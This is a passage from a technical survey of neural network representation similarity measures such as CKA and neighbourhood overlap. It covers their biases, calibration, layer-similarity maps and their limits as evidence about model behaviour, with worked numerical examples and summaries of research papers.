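| Neighbourhood overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that CKA showed apparent convergence mostly because wider and deeper models have higher chance scores. They propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are close to which. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because networks that converged in every respect would also share their neighbourhoods. They found the same pattern when comparing video models with language models.

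They also argue that the models share neighbours but not the distances to them. Their evidence is that Gaussian CKA with a very narrow bandwidth fell to about zero after calibration. This evidence is weaker, because the test may have missed real agreement. The raw scores were close to 1, as they are for any two layers when the bandwidth is too narrow.

### Whether global similarity still grows

In the table's debiased row, the correlation falls from 0.65 to −0.01. The bias in ordinary CKA can't explain this fall, because debiased CKA has a chance level of about zero at any width. The fall must come from the way the maximum over layers is calibrated.

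Shi and colleagues make a similar argument about CKA in general. The chance level of the maximum similarity across layers grows with effective dimension, so calibration can subtract more from larger models even when the similarity of their best-matching layers hasn't fallen. In the LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and the researchers could predict this drop from each model's features without comparing any models. When they compared fixed layers instead, at middle depth or at the end, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, calibration didn't reverse the trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right because their result removes the main evidence against convergence but doesn't establish it.

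Neighbourhood overlap also depends on the sample size, though not through its chance level. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap falls sharply on larger sets of inputs. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so the comparison becomes much finer. Shi and colleagues, who discuss this result, raised the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of inputs, and the overlap stayed almost stable in the models they tested this way. Studies that use this measure should therefore report the number of neighbours and the number of inputs.

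*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that CKA and neighbourhood overlap differ in two ways at once. CKA is global and uses the sizes of similarities, while neighbourhood overlap is local and uses only their order. To separate these differences, the paper builds a minimum spanning tree for each network, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. It then counts the links that appear in both trees. This global measure still rose with capability after the same calibration.

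When they also required shared links to have similar lengths, the trend flattened at both local and global scales. They weighted each shared link by exp(−|log(a/b)|/t), where a and b are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling and t sets the tolerance. A 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91 at t = 1, but only 0.00007 at t = 0.01, the setting they call moderate. The networks clearly don't share exact distances, but this test is too strict to rule out convergence on approximate distances.

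Shi and colleagues question whether the spanning tree is a global measure, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the image and text models they studied, these links made up about 88% of those shared by both trees. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but the researchers could not establish that their number grows with model size.

Xiong and colleagues credit Gröger and colleagues with correcting overconfident claims, but argue that an empirical zero point doesn't fix the bias from sampling too few inputs or neurons. In the earlier example, two perfectly aligned populations score 0.40 because only some of their neurons are sampled, and no choice of zero point would raise that score to 1. This objection matters most for brain recordings, and less for the 204 pairs of artificial networks, where every neuron in the compared layers was available.

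Two of the original Platonic researchers, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung, have since used debiased CKA. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked a language model to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 captions and compared its activations with a vision model's. The score was 0.184 when they averaged the language model's activations over the prompt and 0.410 when they averaged them over the text it then wrote. So substantial global similarity can remain after debiasing, and it depends heavily on which activations one records. The study wasn't a reply to Gröger and colleagues. Its main experiments used a single language model, so it doesn't show whether the similarity grows with capability.

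Confirming the trend would not settle the philosophical part of the claim. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring from similar representations that they all represent a single underlying reality.

### "Not unrelated" and "the same"

All 204 pairs of models were significantly similar by both CKA and neighbourhood overlap. Most had p-values of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. This doesn't contradict the loss of the trend in CKA, because the shuffling test can show only that two networks are related, not how similar they are. Any two networks that respond to the content of the same images are related, and with enough inputs even a true CKA of 0.02 would be significant.

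Testing whether two networks are the same requires the null hypothesis that the distance between them is zero, which shuffling the inputs can't test. Because CKD is an MMD with neurons as the samples, one can instead pool the neurons of both layers, randomly reassign them to the two layers many times, and check whether the observed CKD² is unusually large compared with the reassigned values. This tests whether both sets of neurons come from the same population, which is a stronger condition than zero distance.

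A small sample may fail to detect a difference, so a large p-value in this second test doesn't prove that two networks are the same either. A researcher who wants to claim that they are practically the same should decide in advance how large a distance would still count as the same, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. The distance between one of the networks and a copy retrained from different random weights is a natural reference for that limit. Chun and colleagues likewise use the similarity between two animals' brains as a benchmark for the similarity between a brain and a model.

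## Reading a map of similarities between layers

A CKA score measures how similar two layers' representations are. To see how representations change through a network, researchers compute the score for every pair of layers and plot the scores as a heatmap, with one row and one column per layer and brighter colours for higher scores. The rows and columns can represent layers from the same network or from two different networks.

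### Making the map

1. Choose the inputs. The map describes how the layers respond to these inputs and may look different for others.
2. Decide what one row of the activation matrix stands for. In an image network it is usually one image. A language model produces an activation vector for every token, so a row can be the last token of a text, the average over its tokens, or each token separately.
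3. Decide where to read each layer. In a transformer, this could be the residual stream after the layer or a point inside the attention or feed-forward computation.
4. Run the inputs through the network and record all the chosen layers, keeping the inputs in the same order.
5. Compute the score for every pair of layers and plot it. One network with 32 layers has 496 distinct pairs, and a map between networks of 80 and 32 layers has 2,560 cells.

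The second choice is easy to overlook. In the study by Wang, Isola and Cheung, averaging over different tokens more than doubled the score. Using every token gives many more rows than using one token per text, but tokens from the same text are not independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of rows.

Memory is often the main obstacle. If a layer outputs 16,384 numbers per image, storing its activations for 10,000 images takes about 0.66 gigabytes, and a deep network can have hundreds of such layers. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, solved this by splitting the inputs into small batches. For each batch b, they compute Gram matrices K_b and L_b and the unbiased HSIC estimate from the previous section. They average these estimates over the batches and only then divide:

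CKA = mean HSIC_u(K_b, L_b) / √(mean HSIC_u(K_b, K_b) · mean HSIC_u(L_b, L_b)).

The unbiased estimator is essential here. With the ordinary estimator, two unrelated layers of 4,096 independent neurons each would score about 4,096/(4,096 + 256) = 0.94 on batches of 256, and averaging over more batches would not correct this.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the batch averages converge to the estimates for the full dataset. The unbiased HSIC is an average over all groups of four different inputs. A random split of the data gives every group of four the same chance of landing in a single batch, so all groups count equally. Repeating the split many times removes the remaining randomness. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256 and went through the test images ten times.

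### Patterns that architecture can produce

In a map comparing a network with itself, the main diagonal is always 1 because each layer is compared with itself. The values beside it are usually high too, since one layer rarely changes the representation completely. Networks with residual connections, which add each module's output to a running sum, show another pattern, and a small example shows that it can appear without any learning.

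Suppose a stream of three neurons carries responses to the four inputs A, B, C and D. At the start, neuron 1 is 2 for A and B and −2 for C and D, and the other neurons are 0. Module 1 adds 1 to neuron 2 for A and C and −1 for B and D. Module 2 adds 1 to neuron 3 for A and D and −1 for B and C. The linear CKA between every two stages is:

| | Stream at start | Module 1 output | Stream after 1 | Module 2 output | Stream after 2 |
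|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream at start | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Module 1 output | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Stream after 1 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Module 2 output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Stream after 2 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1 |

The stream stays similar from layer to layer because each module adds little to it, while a module's own output resembles almost no other layer's output. The two kinds of stage alternate, so the map looks like a grid. Kornblith and colleagues found this grid in a 62-layer residual image network (ResNet) and attributed it to the architecture. When they mapped the stream and the insides of the modules separately, they found that layers working at the same image resolution resembled each other more than layers working at different resolutions, a pattern the grid had obscured.

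A block is a square of high scores along the diagonal, where several consecutive layers resemble each other. In a residual network, a mild block can also appear just because each layer adds its output to the stream, as the high scores between the stream's three states suggest.

Maps between two separately trained networks are more informative about training than a map of one network against itself, where the diagonal is always bright. The layer-matching test of 2019 checked for a bright diagonal between separately trained networks. But two networks of the same design also share properties they had before training. Drawing the same map for untrained copies is a control that takes little compute, and a pattern that also appears there is poor evidence about what the networks learned.

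### Networks with more layers than they need

One of the first uses of CKA maps was to find unnecessary depth. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues mapped the image networks they had deepened by repeating layers. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but further repetition reduced it. At eight times the original depth, the map showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which fits the early plateau in probe accuracy described above.

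The two results together support the claim that the later layers did not make the classes easier to read out. The map alone would be weaker evidence, because linear CKA can stay high while small components change. Other maps in the study compared networks of different depths. The extra layers of a deeper network seemed to fit between the layers of a shallower one, so layers corresponded by relative position rather than by number.

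Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets up to 224 layers deep or ten times the standard width, repeating the training ten times for each design. Small networks showed only the grid. As the networks grew deeper or wider, a large block appeared, mostly in the last two of the three stages. It also appeared in networks without residual connections, so the addition those connections perform can't fully explain it. With fewer training images, narrower networks developed blocks too. The block therefore seems to depend on a network's size relative to the amount of training data.

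Within a block, probe accuracy hardly improved from layer to layer. Nguyen and colleagues also deleted modules one at a time, leaving the residual connections in place. Deleting modules from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with a block, but clearly reduced it in networks without one. The deletions are much stronger evidence of redundancy than the map, because they test how the network performs without those layers.

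Each training run had its own block, but the layers inside the block were highly dissimilar between runs. Layers outside it had similar counterparts in other runs.

### Blocks made by a few inputs

The formula for linear CKA in terms of principal components explains how this can happen. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variation in two layers, CKA is approximately (u₁·v₁)², the squared cosine between the layers' first response patterns. All the layers in each block shared such a component, and removing it from the activations almost erased the block.

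Two years later, in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, the same researchers measured how strongly each test image contributed to that component (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022). Most images contributed little, but a few contributed orders of magnitude more than the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same design. Each network responded strongly to its own small set of images, which accounts for the dissimilar blocks.

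Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the block in all three runs of a 164-layer network, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. Plain blue images activated the "blue" network even more strongly than the photographs they came from, but plain white images did not.

A few images can determine a similarity score. Suppose two layers respond to 1,000 images with 100 neurons each. For 990 of the images, every activation is an independent value with variance 1, so the two layers are unrelated and each activation vector has a length of about 10. In each layer, the other ten images produce vectors of length 100 that all point in the same direction. The shared component then has an eigenvalue of about 10·100²·0.99 = 99,000, compared with about 1,000 for each of the 100 ordinary components. Debiased CKA is about 99,000²/(99,000² + 100·1,000²) = 0.99. Without the ten images, it is about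 0. Someone could use this sensitivity to alter a score deliberately.

The layers in a block no longer looked alike once the dominant images were removed, so they must have been changing the representation of the remaining images. The deletion experiment still shows that the network could do without some of these layers. When Nguyen and colleagues penalized the first principal component during training, the block disappeared and accuracy on new images did not fall.

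Language models may have an equivalent. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied massive activations, which are extremely large values that appear in a few neurons for a small number of tokens. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 attention and feed-forward sublayers, sublayer 14 adds these values to the residual stream, and sublayers 70 and 72 cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In the models they examined, the sublayers in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to the affected neurons. A linear CKA map of the raw stream could therefore show a block covering most of the network if the sample contains such tokens. Sun and colleagues did not compute CKA, so this is an expectation from the formula.

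Before interpreting a block as redundancy, it helps to list the inputs or tokens with the longest activation vectors, then redraw the map without the top 1% and again without the top 10%. A Gaussian or cosine kernel reduces the influence of these long vectors but may not remove it. In the image networks, blocks were weaker with these kernels, and removing the dominant images eliminated the blocks in every case.

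### Language models at matching depths

If independently trained language models process text in similar stages, a map between two of them should have a bright diagonal. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) looked for this pattern among 24 open-weight models from five developers, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the last token's activation at the end of every layer. They compared layers using the neighbourhood overlap described in the previous section instead of CKA, with ten neighbours and cosine distance.

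One example concerns a text about ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of its ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Many of these shared neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared six of ten, but layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. The text's nearest neighbours thus changed with depth in similar ways in both models.

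To test for a diagonal across all the models, Wolfram and Schein had to define one for maps that aren't square. If the models have n and m layers, with n at least m, their "generalized diagonal" contains every cell (i, j) for which

j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m.

They compared the average similarity inside this band with the average outside it, and the inside average was higher for every pair of models. An ordinary t-test gave a p-value of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷, but it assumes the cells are independent, which they aren't, because neighbouring cells share layers. So they also built artificial maps by resampling patches of 5 × 5 cells, which keeps the local similarities but scrambles the diagonal. The largest p-value from this second test was 0.0048, so the result holds for each pair without a further correction for testing many pairs.

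The test is less specific for models of very different depth. For Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, with 32, the band contains 32 × 49 = 1,568 of the 2,560 cells, or 61%. Passing then means only that early layers of one model and late layers of the other are less similar than the remaining pairs of layers. The more precise claim that layers match in proportion to their depth is based on plots of each layer's closest counterpart. For all pairs of models, these counterparts stayed near proportional depth, with some stretching. Between Llama and Mistral, the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of Llama matched a few in Mistral.

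Changing the number of neighbours did not affect the diagonal, but changing the inputs did. The diagonal persisted for film reviews and became weak when one model read English books and the other read German translations. Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version showed a strong diagonal at all depths on web text. Their later layers were much less similar on prompts that tested instruction following, so a map made only from web text would not have shown most of the tuning's effect.

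This is good evidence that models share a sequence of local neighbourhoods on ordinary web text. It doesn't show whether CKA would produce the same diagonal, and Wolfram and Schein note that some earlier studies with other measures did not find one. Wolfram and Schein also suggest that matching layers may perform similar functions, with early layers parsing the text and middle layers doing more abstract work that small models compress. The map can't test whether the functions are similar, because two layers can have the same neighbours for different reasons, or because both group texts by a superficial feature such as a mention of Twitter.

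### Eleven points in every layer

A transformer layer contains several computations, and a map with one reading per layer can't separate them. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded activations at 11 points in each layer, including the queries, keys and values in attention and the input, intermediate values and output of the feed-forward network. A model with 32 layers has 352 such points and 61,776 distinct pairs of them. They compared six base models of 3 billion to 14 billion parameters with versions trained further for reasoning, using 87 mathematics problems and one row of activations per token.

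A map of that size is hard to read by eye, so they reduced it to one coordinate per point with a method from brain research:

1. Compute linear CKA between all the points in a model.
2. In each row of the map, keep only the highest 10% of scores.
3. Measure how similar every two of these reduced rows are. Two points count as close if they resemble the same other points.
4. Treat these similarities as the probabilities of a random walk between points, and take the walk's leading informative eigenvector. It gives each point a position along a single axis.
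5. Rotate and shift the reasoning model's positions to match the base model's as closely as possible, and average them within each layer.

A layer's remaining displacement shows how far its place in the network's overall organization has moved. The profiles of the two versions were broadly alike in all six pairs, with a few peaks. In each model, Lee and colleagues selected one run of layers around the peaks, covering 15% to 35% of the model's depth. The peaks did not coincide with the layers whose weights had changed most, and the median rank correlation between displacement and weight change was −0.014.

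To test whether these layers mattered, they then copied them from each reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model of the same design, without further training. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of competition problems. In all 18 combinations of model and test, copying the selected layers gave higher accuracy than copying the same number of layers from elsewhere did on average. The 95% confidence interval for that advantage excluded zero in eight of the 18.

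Choosing the layers directly from changes in their CKA scores gave lower average accuracy in all 18 cases, so the extra steps after CKA seem to have been useful. The choice of inputs also mattered. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the harder competition problems, they selected different layers in most models, and copying these brought less consistent gains, even on the competition problems.

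The copying experiment is evidence that the highlighted layers contain weights that help another model reason. Few layer maps can support that claim, but the experiment doesn't show that reasoning takes place only in those layers. In one model family with public training checkpoints, the pattern had almost fully formed after 12,000 training steps, yet accuracy on the competition problems later rose by another 13 to 18 points.

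### Maps of change within one model

The rows and columns of a map can also stand for moments in training. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024) compared single layers with themselves at different points in training, over up to 4,000 passes through the training images. Many of the maps contained blocks, which indicate periods of slow change separated by faster transitions. The transitions happened at about the same time in most layers of a vision transformer, but not in those of a ResNet.

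Sharon and Dar link the blocks to three phases of training, in which a network first learns general features, then memorizes unusual or mislabelled images, and finally fits all its training data. The evidence for this link is better at the second boundary between phases than at the first. They placed the second where the training error fell below 0.001, but marked the first by hand with the help of the CKA maps, so its agreement with the blocks partly results from how they chose it.

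Researchers studying language models usually compare a base model with a fine-tuned one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked why reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers according to a reward, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on answers supplied from outside. They took models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task through each method and compared each model's representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the base model's. They measured similarity with a local version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

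The models performed about equally well on the new task, so the gap isn't simply a result of one having learned more. The comparison supports the claim that supervised fine-tuning rearranged the representation of unrelated text more than reinforcement learning did. But it gives one score per model and no map, so it can't show which layers changed. It also suggests, but doesn't establish, that the rearrangement caused the forgetting. In a small image experiment in the same study, the size of the change in activations explained 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, while the change in the network's output probabilities on the new task explained 96%.

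Two studies break the change down by layer. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge answers, using labels from a weaker model, and measured CKA and CCA distances from the original model at different depths. The change was concentrated in the middle and final layers. A method that held the model close to its original representations generally reduced these distances, but the best version was not the one with the smallest distances. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Across 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning, the largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, and about ten features accounted for most of the change. The autoencoder could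 identify these features, many of which concerned formatting and the scaffolding of reasoning, whereas a CKA map could at most have shown which layers changed.

CKA is not always the best measure for comparing a model before and after further training, because the two versions start with shared coordinates and CKA ignores rotations. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) trained a language model on seven tasks in a row by three methods and measured directly how far each activation had moved. On mathematics texts, the model trained by one method had the lowest CKA with the original, 0.13, but a second method had moved the activations further, by 97% of their size. Direct movement matters to a later layer or probe that still relies on the old coordinates, while CKA shows whether the inputs have kept their arrangement. Neither measure shows whether the change was harmful, and the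 second method in fact improved the model's predictions on these texts the most.

### Comparing whole networks

A map contains hundreds or thousands of scores, but researchers sometimes need a single number to compare two networks. They often take the highest score in the map, but this score needs the calibration described in the previous section and reflects only one pair of layers. The multi-level transport method mentioned earlier matches all the layers jointly.

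Khandaita and Gerken instead combine several layers of each network before comparing them. They turn each layer's centered Gram matrix into the transition probabilities of a random walk between inputs. They then multiply the layers' transition matrices, so that the walk takes one step according to each layer in turn. Finally, they compute CKA between the two networks' products and call the result AD-CKA, for "alternating diffusion".

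Centering the product of two such matrices gives K₂K₁ up to a constant, where K₁ and K₂ are the centered Gram matrices of the two layers. A response pattern missing from either layer therefore disappears, so the method emphasizes patterns that persist through the chosen layers. In the toy residual network, combining the three states of the stream leaves only the pattern of neuron 1, because the stream contained nothing else at the start.

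Khandaita and Gerken tested the measure on groups of ten networks that differed only in their random seed. Across the 45 pairs in each group, they correlated the dissimilarity of the representations with the difference in accuracy or in output probabilities. A higher correlation means the measure better tracks how differently the networks behave.

| Network | Difference in | CKA | AD-CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
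| BERT (language) | Accuracy | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM2 (language) | Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| BERT | Outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| SmolLM2 | Outputs | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 (images) | Accuracy | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| ResNet101 (images) | Accuracy | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| VGG11 (images) | Accuracy | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| VGG19 (images) | Accuracy | −0.20 | 0.10 |

AD-CKA did better in five of the eight comparisons and worse in three, including both ResNets. The correlations are also uncertain because each network appears in nine of the 45 pairs. For language models, using several layers seems to add information about accuracy that a single layer lacks. But layers spread across the whole depth worked best for accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for outputs, so a researcher with a new question would not know in advance which layers to combine.

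The theory behind alternating diffusion assumes that the features specific to each layer are independent given the features the layers share. This can't hold exactly, because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before it. Khandaita and Gerken sometimes use widely spaced layers to reduce the problem. The number of layers is also limited because differences between eigenvalues compound. If one component has twice the eigenvalue of another in each of ten layers, it has 1,024 times the eigenvalue in their product, and the score then mostly reflects that component.

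## Checking whether similar representations mean similar behaviour

A similarity score can be low for networks that behave alike, or high for networks that behave differently. With linear CKA, both errors often come from the weight it gives to large components. A difference in a large component that later layers don't use can lower the score without affecting the output, while removing a small component that they use can change the output with almost no effect on the score.

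The most direct way to compare the behaviour of two classifiers is to measure the share of inputs on which they give different answers. Comparing their accuracy is coarser, because two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs if they make mistakes on different inputs.

### Low scores for networks that behave alike

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single activation vector can drive linear CKA with the original layer almost to zero. Suppose we move the vector for one of n inputs by a distance c. This creates a component whose response pattern is large for that input and nearly zero for the rest, with an eigenvalue that grows like c². Because CKA weights each overlap by the product of the eigenvalues, this component eventually outweighs everything else in the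 altered layer, while the original layer barely varies along the same pattern. As c grows, the score approaches

(1/(n − 1)) · (||x||²/m) · √γ,

where x is the input's original centered activation vector, m is the average squared length of all the centered vectors and γ is the original layer's effective dimension. For an input of typical length, with n = 10,000 and γ = 100, the limit is 0.001.

The vector has to move a long way to lower CKA substantially. In a layer of 100 independent neurons with variance 1, a typical activation vector has length 10. Moving one of 10,000 vectors by 100 leaves CKA at about 0.99, while moving it by 1,000 lowers CKA to about 0.10. The network's behaviour hardly changes in either case, because at most one input can get a different answer. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the movement, no answer changes.

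The theorem also covers moving a whole group of inputs. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. The points within each cube kept their relative positions, but CKA between the original and new arrangements fell below 0.2, both for the linear kernel and for a Gaussian kernel with σ at the median distance. Under the theorem, the limit for the linear kernel is about 0.11 as the cubes move further apart.

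They repeated this with the last hidden layer of a trained image network, moving the representations of one class in a direction that kept them on the same side of the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to almost 0, although one linear classifier was over 90% accurate on both versions. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what CKA is being used to measure. The distances between classes did change, and CKA is designed to respond to distances. But the low score does not show that a classifier could no longer treat the two versions alike.

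Copying neurons can have the same effect without any outliers. Yamins and Nayebi prove this with a construction that we can apply to the two neurons of the square, whose responses are uncorrelated and equally strong. One network has M copies of the first neuron and one of the second, and the other has one copy of the first and M of the second. Each network divides a neuron's outgoing weight among its copies, so the next layer receives exactly the same input in both. The eigenvalues are in the ratio M to 1 in one layer and 1 to M in the other, which gives

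CKA = 2M/(M² + 1).

The CKA score is 0.6 for three copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. CCA would give a perfect score in every case, because an invertible linear map turns either layer into the other. Two layers that match exactly up to a linear map can therefore still have a low raw CKA score. Yamins and Nayebi also show that CKA returns to 1 if the copies are merged so that each distinct neuron counts once, but this requires knowing which neurons are redundant.

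### Training a network to show a chosen map

Davari and colleagues also altered whole CKA maps. They started with an image network that was 85.9% accurate and trained it further using an objective with two terms. One term kept the outputs close to the original network's, and the other pushed the CKA map towards a chosen target. The procedure reduced the second term's weight whenever accuracy on held-out images fell too far.

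| Target | Accuracy, linear CKA map | Accuracy, Gaussian CKA map |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They could even make the map resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In another experiment, they trained wide residual networks, whose maps initially had the structures typical of such networks, to produce the map of a narrow one. Accuracy stayed between 93.2% and 94.1%.

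The objective did not specify how to change the map, but training produced the kind of shift that the theorem describes. When the researchers plotted the last hidden layer of the network with similar layers throughout, they saw that part of one class had moved far away from all the other images.

These results show that a network's behaviour cannot be inferred from its map alone, because networks with very different maps can have nearly the same accuracy. This matters most when someone else supplies the model and its training history is unknown, a case that Davari and colleagues highlight.

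### High scores for networks that differ

A linear CKA very close to 1 does guarantee something. Yamins and Nayebi prove that one layer must then be close to a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, so a linear map can predict one from the other. For two layers of equal width, their bound implies that the share of variation such a map leaves unexplained is at most

√(2r(1 − CKA)/γ),

where r is at most the total number of neurons in the two layers and γ is the effective dimension of the predicted layer. For two layers of 64 neurons with γ = 50, a CKA of 0.99 leaves at most 23% unexplained, but a CKA of 0.9 leaves up to 72%. Scores that look high in a published map can therefore guarantee very little.

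Even a small unexplained share can contain what matters. Suppose we delete some of a layer's principal components and compare the result with the original. The remaining patterns are identical in both, so the eigenvalue formula simplifies to

CKA = √(sum of the remaining λᵢ² / sum of all λᵢ²).

The similarity score responds little to small components. In the earlier example of a layer with one eigenvalue of 10 and twenty of 1, deleting one of the twenty smaller components gives a score of √(119/120), or 0.996. If only that component showed whether a photograph contained snow, a linear probe for snow would fall from perfect accuracy to chance. Deleting all twenty removes two-thirds of the layer's variation and still gives a score of 0.91.

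In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) measured this effect in BERT, an early language model. They deleted the last layer's components one at a time, from the smallest up, and trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews. A measure counted as detecting the deletion once the dissimilarity it gave exceeded the dissimilarity between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. With all components in place, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for chance.

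| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detected the change, the probe had lost more than half its advantage over guessing. A high CKA is therefore poor evidence that two layers contain the same usable information. The experiment does not show how BERT's own outputs would have changed, because a probe can use information that the network ignores.

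### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks' representations can also look similar because the inputs are similar. If two photographs are nearly identical, almost any network will give them similar activations in its early layers, whatever it has learned. Davari and colleagues compared a properly trained image network with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers had high CKA scores in both comparisons, although their filters looked completely different and they were not equally useful when tested with probes.

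Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat the similarity between inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate. They made two scrambled copies of a pretrained image network by adding large random numbers to all its weights, then compared the copies' first layers on 20 images and found a CKA of 0.99. The pretrained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images should share many features, but their CKA was only 0.95. With so few images, finite-sample bias may also have raised both scores.

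Their correction subtracts from each layer's Gram matrix K the part that the inputs' own Gram matrix K₀ can predict:

K − αK₀, where α = Σᵢⱼ K₀ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ K₀ᵢⱼ².

They do the same for L, remove any negative eigenvalues so that both results are valid kernel matrices, and compute CKA as usual. For example, suppose K = 3K₀ + P and L = 3K₀ + Q, where K₀, P and Q are centered, have length 1 and do not overlap. Ordinary CKA is 9/10, entirely because of K₀. The correction leaves P and Q, whose CKA is 0. In the experiment, the correction lowered the score of the scrambled pair to 0.43 and that of the related pair to 0.72, so the related pair scored higher, as expected.

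Cui and colleagues tested whether each measure could distinguish related networks from random ones. They compared a network pretrained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on a smaller image collection, and used pairs of scrambled networks to find the range of scores that unrelated networks produce. With ordinary CKA, all 50 related pairs scored above this range in the first of eight blocks of layers, 94% did in the second, and none did from the third onwards. The corrected version distinguished all 50 pairs in the first four blocks but failed in the last four. The later failures may reflect real differences, since networks trained on different data need not share their later features.

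Calibration by shuffling can't detect this problem, because even untrained networks respond to the same images and so look more similar than they do after shuffling. Detecting it requires a comparison with untrained networks or a correction like this one. But a trained network may preserve some similarities between inputs because they are useful, and subtracting K₀ discards those too.

### What activations alone cannot determine

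Swapping the "cat" and "dog" outputs of a classifier leaves all its hidden layers unchanged, so any measure of representational similarity that gives identical layers a perfect score will still give them one. But the classifier now mislabels every cat and dog it used to label correctly.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a related result about learning. Take one network and two tasks that differ in their labels, and consider how each task would change the weights of the output layer:

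1. For an input with activation vector a, the gradient is the product of a and an error vector e, which has one entry per output and contains the differences between the predicted and the correct probabilities.
2. The inner product of the gradients for two inputs is therefore (a·a′)(e·e′).
3. Sweeney averages the square of this product over pairs of inputs, one from each task, and normalizes the result to a cosine called Fisher alignment.
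4. Suppose that the first task uses outputs 1 to 10 and the second uses outputs 11 to 20, and that training on each task masks the outputs it doesn't use. The two error vectors then have no nonzero entries in common, so e·e′ is always 0 and so is the alignment.
5. The alignment of either task with itself is 1.

The activations are identical in steps 4 and 5, so any measure that depends only on activations, such as CKA, must give the same score in both. Therefore, no formula can convert CKA into Fisher alignment. Sweeney does not claim that CKA is always uninformative. The theorem concerns the output layer of tasks that share one set of outputs, so it doesn't cover a new task with its own output layer. The alignment is exactly 0 only because the labels don't overlap.

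Sweeney produced the same situation without masking in a test on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. He kept the prompts fixed and changed the words that stood for the answers, so the activations were identical across tasks. The aim was to pick the task whose training data would help most with another task. Measures based on activations were correct 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a method that also used the errors was correct 66.7% of the time. Activation measures were competitive when the tasks came from 100 different domains of text.

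Kernel methods can also use the errors. Sweeney shows that Fisher alignment is the cosine between two mean embeddings of pairs of activations and errors, with the kernel (a·a′)²(e·e′)². The limitation therefore comes from leaving out everything after the chosen layer, so a richer kernel over activations alone would not remove it.

### Benchmarks that compare measures with behaviour

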